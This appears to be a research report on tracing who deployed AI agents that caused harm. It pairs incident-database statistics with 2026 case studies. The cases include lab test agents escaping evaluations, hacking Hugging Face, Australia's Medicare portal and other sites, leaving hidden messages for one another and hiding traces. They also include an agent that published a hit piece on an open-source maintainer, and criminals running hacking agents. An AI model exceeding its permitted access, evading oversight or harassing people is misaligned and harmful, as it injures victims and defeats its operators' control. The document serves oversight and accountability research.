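This result is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all of the incidents happened in training, evaluations, simulations or a developer's own internal work, and in most the developer reported its own agent. The company was typically developer, model vendor and deployer at once, and it had the logs. Only one incident involved an agent in ordinary deployment, and its rating was low and its operator is listed as unknown. One case can't support a rate, and Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their collection cannot show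 how common such behaviour is. They also excluded incidents known only from the press and incidents in which a human directed the misuse, so they too would have left out many cases with a hidden deployer.

### Harms that never reach a catalogue

Most of these collections rely on somebody choosing to publish. Richards and colleagues note that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, that only a very small fraction of reported incidents reach the AI Incident Database, and that almost all the articles in it are in English. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports each. Famous companies make better stories, which probably raises the share of incidents attributed to a named person or firm. Celebrity deepfakes also make good stories but lower that share, so press coverage could bias the attribution rate in either direction.

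*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that its sources favoured acute, alarming and legally visible events. Harms that build up gradually, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, are easy to miss because they rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. The study didn't code who provided or deployed the systems, so even a large and carefully read collection of incidents may not help with attribution.

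Developers and deployers, who have the best information, often don't share it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that they can collect full records of their own systems, while public databases contain only what somebody reported publicly or volunteered. A vendor that traces an abusive agent to a customer and closes the account has linked the agent to an account, and perhaps to a name, but the case won't appear in a public database if the vendor doesn't publish it.

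Other harms go unrecorded because nobody recognises them as an agent's work. The dentist's patients may well assume that an angry person wrote the emails. If she thinks so too, the police will file her complaint as harassment, and no database of AI incidents will include it. Such cases are missing from both the total and the count of successful attributions. If they are traced to a person or firm less often than recorded cases are, which seems likely, the recorded attribution rate is too high.

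People also make the opposite error, blaming an AI agent for a human mistake. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI team found this discrepancy when they checked each report against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records conflicted with their sources, and seven more remained unconfirmed.

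An "unknown" may also be temporary. An editor who enters a case in the week of the first article will often have no name to record. If police find the culprit six months later, the press may have lost interest, and the database changes only if someone notices. In Lemieux and Abouzeid's one deployed case, the operator later came forward. Counting early unknowns as final makes the attribution rate too low. But the names in the AI Incident Database are only "alleged", and every wrong name inflates the rate.

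These errors don't cancel out predictably. The missing cases are probably harder to attribute than the recorded ones when the harm is to strangers, but I expect many missing cases of harm to deployers to be easy to attribute, because a firm whose agent deleted the firm's own files knows who was responsible and has good reason not to report it.

### How far the true share could be from the recorded one

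The effect of missing harms can be worked out without knowing which way they lean. Let *a* be the share of recorded harms with a name, *k* the number of unrecorded harms for each recorded one, and *f* the share of unrecorded harms for which somebody found a name. The true share is

(*a* + *k* × *f*) / (1 + *k*).

In Richards and colleagues' data, at least one party was known in 90.6% of incidents, so *a* = 0.906. If one harm goes unrecorded for each recorded one, *k* = 1. The share of unrecorded harms with a known party, *f*, is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The share of all harms with a known party would then be between 45.3% (0.906 / 2, if *f* = 0) and 95.3% (1.906 / 2, if *f* = 1).

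The range grows quickly as more harms go unrecorded.

| Unrecorded harms for each recorded one | At least one party known | Both parties known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 71.5% |
| 0.5 | 60.4% to 93.7% | 47.7% to 81.0% |
| 1 | 45.3% to 95.3% | 35.8% to 85.8% |
| 3 | 22.7% to 97.7% | 17.9% to 92.9% |
| 9 | 9.1% to 99.1% | 7.2% to 97.2% |

The dentist needs a known deployer. The share of recorded harms that have one is uncertain, but it lies somewhere between the two columns. If there is one unrecorded harm for each recorded one, the share of all harms with a known deployer could be anywhere from 35.8% to 95.3%.

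The width of each range is *k* / (1 + *k*), which doesn't depend on *a*. Better research into the recorded incidents would therefore shift the range but not narrow it. For the range to be no wider than ten percentage points, a database would have to miss at most one harm for every nine it recorded.

Assuming that unrecorded harms are no more likely than recorded ones to be attributable to a person or firm lowers the top of the range for *k* = 1 from 95.3% to 90.6%. This assumption is plausible for harms to strangers, but poor where firms hide their own agents' accidents. It also does not raise the bottom of the range, which is the end that matters to anyone worried about untraceable agents.

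*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough way to check the guess that there is one unrecorded harm for each recorded one. It compares incidents with "agent" in the title in two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. One had 16 such incidents and the other had 20, but only six appeared in both, so together they contained 30 different incidents.

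Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, returning it, and counting how many fish in the next catch have marks. The same arithmetic, applied to the overlap between the two databases, gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents. About 23 of those would be in neither database, or about 0.8 missing incidents for each recorded one.

This estimate is very fragile because it rests on an overlap of six incidents and assumes that each database finds incidents independently of the other. Both rely heavily on the press and tend to pick up the same famous cases, which makes the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues warn that duplicates in their own registry can't be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and aren't random samples. A harm that nobody recognised as an agent's work won't enter either database. There is therefore probably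 more than one unrecorded harm for each recorded one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also treats database counts as a lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported.

All these bounds concern AI harms in general, since Richards and colleagues' data include car crashes, social media feeds and facial recognition. There is no recorded share for agents specifically.

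### What a sound measurement would need

To measure the attribution rate, a researcher would first need a defined set of harms, collected whether or not they had been solved. The set could be every complaint about harassment, fraud or intrusion that a group of mail providers, hosting firms and police forces received in a given month, or a random sample if there were too many. The researcher would then decide which complaints probably involved an agent and keep the unsolved ones in the total.

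Separating harms by AI agents from other harms is difficult even with written records. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched two databases by product name, tag and title and found 695 incidents. They then read a random sample of 280 records the search had not selected and found 23 more that belonged. If the same share of all 2,775 unselected records belonged, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the estimated total. Reading a random sample by hand at least lets researchers estimate how many incidents a search misses. Where the evidence is weak, it would be better to grade the agent's involvement as certain, probable or possible and report a separate rate for each grade.

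Mandatory company reports can't be used to estimate how often AI-caused harms can be attributed. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but each report identifies the provider. The share of reported harms attributable to a provider would therefore be close to 100%, and the calculation would leave out every harm whose provider never learned of it.

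Harms to the deployer should be counted separately, because a combined figure can hide a low attribution rate for harms to strangers. Suppose 60 of 100 harms fell on whoever deployed the agent and 40 fell on strangers. If investigators identified the deployer in all 60 of the first group, which are the easy cases, and in 10 of the second, the overall rate would be 70%, but the rate for strangers would be 25%.

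Any attribution rate should also state which level it measures. Ideally, studies would publish a separate rate for each of the four levels, along with the number of cases in which the wrong person or firm was named. Identifying these errors requires independent confirmation, such as a confession, a payment record or a court's finding. Without it, an investigator who always names the registered account holder will score very well, even when a thief had stolen the account.

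The attribution rate needs a time limit because investigators have had little time to solve recently reported cases. For example, they might have solved thirty of sixty harms reported more than a year ago, all within a year of the report, and four of forty reported last month. Dividing all the solved cases by all the harms gives 34%, while the one-year rate, which can use only the older cases, is 50%. The time should be counted from the victim's report, since nobody may know when the agent began. Rates at thirty days, six months and one year would also show whether traces tend to fail once vendors delete their logs.

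Finally, the set has to be large enough. If the rate is near 50%, a random sample of a hundred harms gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and four hundred gives about five. The ROGUE-AI catalogue contains only ten harmful incidents with an attacker, gathered over nearly two years, so a researcher relying on published reports might wait a long time for enough cases. Complaints to mail and hosting providers are far more numerous, and the providers' files could also show whether the harm stopped and what stopped it.

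## How long did it take to trace harmful agents that came from AI companies?

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that agents they were testing or training had broken into other people's computers. In the cases with known dates, the companies took between nine days and about seven months to identify the agents as their own. Yet these should be among the easiest harms to attribute, because one company usually filled every role around the agent and held the logs, and it had no reason to run the agents under a false name.

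The three dates that matter in each case are when the operator learned that its agent was responsible, when the victim learned it, and when the public did. An operator may know for weeks that its agents are misbehaving without knowing whom they have harmed, and a victim who has discovered a break-in may not know for days who did it.

### Two investigations of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of what followed, was an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got onto the internet, which the company had not intended, and inferred that Hugging Face might have solutions to their exercises. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers, took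 credentials and copied private code.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's own report. The report's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions by the agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face published a notice about the intrusion, which it had also reported to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The company could tell that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

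The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents.

On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of the credentials after the attack. It had also found the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the name of an OpenAI server.

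The shared credentials are weaker evidence than the storage account and the server name, which are much harder to explain as coincidence. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, so two unrelated attackers could have picked up the same ones. OpenAI therefore says only that the shared credentials made it possible that the two companies were investigating one incident. Chocron and colleagues describe this split between victim and vendor.

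OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. It told the public the next day, 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's public notice.

The timing of the trace depended a good deal on luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without the alert, the trace would have had to start from another clue, such as the server name that Hugging Face had found. The police might have asked who owned that server, so the trace would probably have succeeded eventually, but it could have taken much longer.

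OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over a server. They shut it down, but OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The warnings came before the attack, so they couldn't have revealed it, but they suggest that the delay had little to do with missing evidence, since OpenAI was already recording what its agents did.

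Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and checked part of its account. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Working out what each agent did would be a huge job, but finding who was responsible hardly depends on it, because one company was running them all. METR also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from what the report notes. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check depended on OpenAI letting the investigators in.

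### The Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia apparently did not know that it had been attacked. The agency runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the agency's website for Medicare statistics. It took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

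OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The Hugging Face attack had prompted this wider review, a spokesperson told ITPro in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The security team had a written record of the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the victim. During that time, on 1 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI emailed the warning on 10 September to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message the following afternoon. In total, OpenAI took 83 days to send the warning, and 84 days passed before anyone read it.

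Even then, the news moved slowly through the government. The agency's security team took until 15 September to confirm that the website had the weakness OpenAI described. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email was sent. The public found out on 24 September, 97 days after the break-in.

A victim who relies on the deployer to learn who was responsible may also have to rely on it to learn what the agent did. OpenAI's first email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reported that by 29 September the company was saying the model had retrieved credentials and internal files. The first statement may have honestly described an unfinished review, but Services Australia had to use it to decide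 how urgently to respond.

The break-in would have been even harder to trace if a paying customer had been running the agent. OpenAI reconstructed it nearly eight weeks later from records of its own training runs. It normally keeps customers' logs for only 30 days, so if a customer's agent had broken in on 19 June, its logs might have been gone by the time of a review in August.

### Cases at Anthropic, Google, Meta and a government tester

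Anthropic also found its own cases by reviewing past tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, which record what a model did in each test, because there were 141,000 of them.

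The search missed a fourth incident, in which a Claude model went wrong in January during a "capture the flag" exercise, a hacking contest in which players look for hidden strings of text. ITPro reported that Anthropic's staff found the transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR for an outside review. Anthropic had held all the evidence for about seven months. This suggests that preparing for outside reviews can help companies find incidents their own searches miss.

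Less is known about Google and Meta. Google publicly confirmed in September that its Gemini models were behind intrusions in May, about four months earlier, but those dates don't show when Google or the victims first knew. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) lists both among the companies that have reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model hacked a company during testing because of the same faulty set-up that had affected Anthropic, according to Evoke Security's *Rogue Agents*. The victim's name isn't public, and Meta was still investigating.

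In a more complicated case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deployed agents that ran on other organisations' models. According to a second-hand account in a blog post by the vendor Evoke Security, the institute ran two hacking challenges 122 times with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned actions on the internet, some against real people and organisations. Agents submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake online identities.

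The project's maintainer, who decides which code to accept, was therefore dealing with people who didn't exist, and checking their names would not have revealed who deployed the agents. If the maintainer had worked out which model was writing, the next step would have been to complain to Anthropic or OpenAI, but neither was running the test. The institute's records were the obvious way to connect the invented contributors with their real deployer, but a maintainer who didn't know about the test had no reason to ask for them.

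### What outsiders could trace

Independent researchers have tried to trace the agents without the companies' logs. They had some evidence because many of the agents opened web pages through urlquery.net, a public service that publishes a report on each page it opens. Anyone can read these reports to see what an agent asked for.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues examined these reports for the research group Transluce in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026). They collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents, and found three attempts to hack public sources of data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded.

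To identify the agents, Cable and colleagues compared the scans with messages that other investigators had found on a public wiki. OpenAI had already confirmed that the agents writing there were its own. The wiki agents and the urlquery agents sought data from many of the same places, used similar methods, and largely stopped on the same day. For example, a wiki user called "ResearchHelperY" asked for the Australian institute's prescription figures on 21 June, and the hacking attempts on that institute were on 20 and 21 June.

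On this basis, Cable and colleagues attribute the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents, and so to OpenAI. They don't directly link the New Mexico attempt to those agents. They are also less sure about the activity in November 2025, which was simpler and might have involved different agents. This caution seems about right, because another company's agents could plausibly visit the same sites if they had similar research tasks.

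But the argument depends on OpenAI's confirmation about the wiki. Without it, the records would show that one group of agents was probably behind both sets of activity, but not whose agents they were.

Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) went further in less time, working for 48 hours with only public data to produce *Rogue Agents Investigation*. Their firm, Asymmetric Security, investigates computer intrusions. The report, published on 1 October, covers activity between March and September, including searches for unpublished files and visits to test versions of official websites. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the firm counted 55 target sites, including those of the FBI's crime statistics service and the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

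Majid and colleagues start from earlier reports that the agents were OpenAI's, and are mostly cautious about what the agents achieved. They found an attempt to hack a US Department of Education database, but no proof that it had worked. Because some records were erased or inaccessible, they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data elsewhere. Smalley observed that no outside expert had confirmed the findings and that the firm had given little detail about how it reached its conclusions. Much of the activity probably did come from OpenAI's agents, given the overlap with what OpenAI had already admitted, but the figure of 55 is not a count of confirmed victims.

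OpenAI did not dispute the attribution when it replied to the Financial Times. It said it was reviewing its models' activity and notifying organisations when it found a potential effect on their systems, and that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which was on the list, said the agents had accessed no private information. Majid told the Financial Times that OpenAI has the main access to the agents' recorded reasoning, while the victims have some records of their own, according to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*. Public data can therefore show that an agent visited a site, but confirming what it took usually requires help from OpenAI or the victim.

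Smaller victims may wait longest. Reuters, as reported by ITPro, found that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on ten further websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. OpenAI said it was reviewing cases by severity and was also looking at milder abuse such as spam. That order is sensible, but it means the case of the teacher, who has no security team and probably no idea where the strange edits came from, will be among the last to be reviewed.

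### The delays compared

The table gives the date each party learned which organisation's agents were responsible. The figures in brackets are the time from the start of the harm to that date.

| Incident | Harm | Operator learned | Victim learned | Public learned | What the attribution rested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) | Victim's evidence matched with OpenAI's |
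| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 11 September (84 days) | 24 September (97 days) | OpenAI's logs and voluntary notice |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | By 30 July | Unknown | 30 July (up to 4 months) | Anthropic's transcripts and voluntary disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August (about 7 months) | Unknown | September (about 8 months) | Anthropic's transcripts and voluntary disclosure |
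| Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | September (about 4 months) | Google's confirmation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By September | The institute's test records |
| 55 websites | March–September | Under review on 1 October | Unknown | 28 September (up to 7 months) | Public records, plus OpenAI's admission about related activity |

In the two cases with full dates, Hugging Face and Medicare, the company behind the agent named itself before any victim or police force did. Journalists and independent researchers mostly added to what was known afterwards, by finding more sites or obtaining documents. Hugging Face is the only case here in which a victim's evidence is known to have helped with the identification.

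The table includes only agents that somebody has already traced, so it doesn't show that all harmful agents get traced. If Anthropic had never found its January transcripts, the fourth case would be missing, and any victim would have had an unexplained intrusion or noticed nothing. The table also understates how long tracing takes, because it leaves out traces that are still unfinished. A long delay doesn't mean that an agent escaped ordinary governance, which depends on why the harm continued.

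### What happened after OpenAI was named

The agent in the Medicare case was traced to OpenAI, a large company with a known address. OpenAI voluntarily apologised, offered to help the affected agencies and promised money for cyber defence, but so far little else has followed. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. If that is right, a formal report might not have changed the outcome.

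OpenAI wasn't clearly obliged to tell the government either. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims, and had said they would welcome a law requiring it.

The government has since moved towards such a law. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review recommended that the government consider requiring reports within a fixed time, and consider options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check its account of what went wrong. It plans to introduce legislation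 in 2027.

A reporting deadline that runs from when the company discovers an incident would shorten only part of the delay. A seven-day limit would have required OpenAI to write to Services Australia by 19 August, 61 days after the break-in instead of 83. No such deadline would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done.

Shortening those 54 days would require someone to check the logs sooner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to. The inquiry's early advice was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report was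 due at the end of November, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Such experts could speed up discovery if they can read the records of training runs themselves, but not if they see only the incidents that the company has already found.

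## What happened when people launched harmful agents anonymously?

OpenAI and Anthropic could trace their own agents because they kept the logs and had no reason to hide. Other people have launched harmful agents from anonymous accounts and rented servers, and some tried to stay hidden. In the best-documented cases, all from 2026, researchers usually found an account or a server and often read the operator's instructions, but they did not publish a legal name.

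### An agent attacks a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. The library is downloaded about 130 million times a month, and the project accepts new code only if a human who understands that code is involved. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement. The proposal answered a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh, who had written up the task so that beginners could learn from it, rejected the code.

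Shambaugh describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts. The agent, which signed itself MJ Rathbun, published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It went through his past contributions to portray him as a hypocrite, looked up personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It blamed the rejection on prejudice and insecurity. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its blog. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

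Shambaugh thought it was impossible to find out whose computer the agent was running on. The agent used OpenClaw, free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Setting up an agent with OpenClaw requires no proof of identity, and no company could switch the agent off centrally. Shambaugh asked the deployer to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. He also told readers who weren't sure whether the agent was theirs to check what it had been doing.

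"Impossible" was probably too strong, because the blog, the comments and the code proposal all went through GitHub. GitHub could have closed the account, and a court could have ordered it to hand over the account's sign-up details and login addresses. Those records might not have identified a careful operator. But Shambaugh's posts don't describe a police complaint or a lawsuit, so they show what a skilled victim can learn from public information, and an investigator with legal powers could learn more.

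A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public activity from GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours into that period. People need sleep, so a program was almost certainly doing the work. The pattern doesn't show whether the agent or its operator decided on the attack, because the operator could have ordered it in a single message and left the same record. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the agent's busiest hours, but it mostly responded to other people, and he concluded that those hours probably reflected when American users were active.

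### The operator comes forward without a name

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. To guard against false claims, Shambaugh had asked anyone who said they ran the agent to send him a secret key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. In the end, the operator published a statement on the agent's own blog, which is good evidence that they controlled the agent but doesn't show that their story was true.

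The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from their own files) with its own accounts, and told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work. After that, by their account, they sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They said that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes them apologizing "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. The operator did not explain why they had left the agent running for six more days.

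The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they didn't know when some lines had appeared. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks in the file that people normally use to make a model misbehave.

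Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without being told to, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an agent. The agent's posts support the first explanation, because they were long and heavily researched, came out faster than a person could have produced them, and read like AI writing. They also used straight apostrophes, whereas the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as if somebody had typed it in a word processor. But no outsider has seen logs of the operator's messages, and the operator had reason to play down their part. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which suggests a possible financial motive, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists.

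These odds are one victim's judgement, and part of the evidence comes from the person under suspicion. The answer matters for judging the operator, though Shambaugh thinks it matters little to the rest of us because targeted harassment is now easy either way. Even in the version of events most favourable to the operator, someone who tells an unsupervised agent to stand its ground and reply without asking first could have foreseen some kind of nasty reply. The problem therefore looks like one of enforcement, because someone is responsible but the public can't name them.

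The operator said they had switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Switching makes it harder for a vendor to notice abuse, but it doesn't remove the evidence. The vendor whose model was used for the attack would still have had a customer account and, for a while, the text of the calls. The kind of search that Chocron and colleagues propose could have found these records, unless the operator was running an open model on their own machine at the time.

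Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it soon became inactive on GitHub. He got much of what a victim might want from tracing an operator without learning who the operator was, and it was partly his choice not to look for a name.

### hackerbot-claw

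Later the same month, another GitHub account began attacking software projects. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes its activity between 21 February and 2 March. The account called itself an autonomous security research agent, said it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for donations in cryptocurrency.

Sharma lists seven target projects, including ones belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog, but says in one passage that the attacker ran its own code in at least four of them and in another that it did so in at least six. The lower figure may be older. Some logs plainly show the attacker's code running, but for Microsoft and Datadog, Sharma infers it from unexplained pauses of two to three minutes. The attacker can have succeeded in at most six of the seven projects, because one attack clearly failed. That project used an AI code reviewer running on Claude,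 which flagged the attacker's planted instructions and did not follow them.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a popular tool that checks software for security flaws. According to a disclosure by its owner, Aqua Security, somebody used a stolen credential to take the project offline, delete years of releases and put a suspicious file on a marketplace for software extensions. The account also left a jokey note on the project's front page saying it had cancelled the leaked credential and the owners were safe now. The note reads like the work of a self-appointed researcher, although the deletions don't fit that explanation.

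Sharma identifies the attacker only by its account name, and the claim that an agent was responsible rests partly on what the account wrote about itself. Sharma's employer, StepSecurity, sells protection against this sort of attack. A determined person with ordinary scripts could also have made six attempts on one project over 18 hours, as this attacker did. Still, the continuous scanning and variety of methods make an agent plausible.

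The account left several leads for an investigator with legal powers. GitHub has the account's sign-up and login records, somebody registered the web domain used in the attacks, and donations may pass through a cryptocurrency exchange that checks its customers' identities. If the account's claim about its model was true, Anthropic or a company reselling its models handled the calls.

### How much researchers learned about four criminal operators

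MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have good intentions, but the operators of four later campaigns were trying to break into other people's computers for their own ends. Researchers learned much more about some of these operators than others.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, came closest to identifying the person behind an agent. Its July report describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the aliases knaithe and KnYuan and tried to attack more than 460 targets. For some of the work, the hacker sent orders over the messaging app Telegram to an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the agent's attempts failed. The hacker carried out the confirmed breaches by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous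 Attacks* (2026) noted that the report also said it could confirm only three successes in total, and did not reconcile the two statements.

As a precaution, the hacker routed American AI tools through a third-party relay, switched off some of the tools' local record-keeping, and emptied folders after use. Unit 42 still places them in Zhuhai, a city in southern China, and says they describe themselves as a security researcher. It supports this with their public GitHub work, including a tool that collects news of software flaws. An alias with a public history is a strong lead because GitHub, a colleague or a past employer may be able to connect it to a person.

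Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The hacker reached DeepSeek directly, so DeepSeek should have a customer record too. A foreign victim would probably need help from Chinese authorities to get that record.

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, learned less about the hacker he watched, but he saw the crimes as they happened. From about 2 October he found some two dozen unprotected control panels for Cairn, a free program that hackers have adopted for directing AI agents. According to *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, the busiest hacker he observed was a Chinese speaker who began on 25 September. Within about three weeks, this person's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over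 100, including sites of the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins.

Each success took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the models, a mix of DeepSeek's and Anthropic's, cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per success. The harm is less certain than the number of break-ins. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, and Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information.

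Reuters identified the victims from the panel, but neither Reuters nor Fagerland named the hacker. The operation involved $5,000 worth of model use. If the hacker bought it, the vendors have account and payment records. If the hacker used stolen accounts, those records would first identify the people they were stolen from.

In November, the firm Malbear Labs reported on Operation Snowball, in which an agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear found more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions on an unprotected server. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Malbear concluded only that the evidence was consistent with a Chinese-origin operator, and did not link the attack to a government.

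The agent's own reports list billing data and a database said to hold millions of patient records. It is unclear from Malbear's account whether anybody checked these claims with the victims, or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations. Because agents can misreport their results, a transcript is much better evidence of what an agent tried to do than of what it achieved.

Symantec researchers reported in October on an agent that revealed even less about its operator. They had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an AI model left open on the internet. The agent was looking for such models to run on at a stranger's expense, and it sent the decoy its full instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords and installing software to mine cryptocurrency.

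The report on the case doesn't identify an operator. Using hijacked models helps hide the operator, because the model's owner sees only an intruder, and the vendor, if there is one, sees only the owner's account. But the agent has to send its instructions to the hijacked model, which may belong to a security company. Symantec's decoy received the instructions but didn't run the agent's tools, so it captured only a plan for an attack. The number of real victims is unknown.

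These differences don't match the amount of damage. The hacker Unit 42 described had little success with the agent but left clues to a city and two aliases, while the one Fagerland described broke into over 100 sites and left hardly any clue except the use of Chinese. That is a weak clue, since hundreds of millions of people read Chinese, anyone can write a prompt in it with a translator, and criminals elsewhere also use DeepSeek because it is cheap.

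### Most of the operators had left a door open

Three of these four criminal campaigns, all but the one Symantec found, came to light because a server was open to the internet. In Fagerland's case, the hacker had left a control panel unprotected, and Operation Snowball's operator had left a working folder exposed. In Unit 42's case, the agent made the mistake. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the hacker's home folder instead of a separate one, which published the hacker's target lists, session logs and passwords for AI services.

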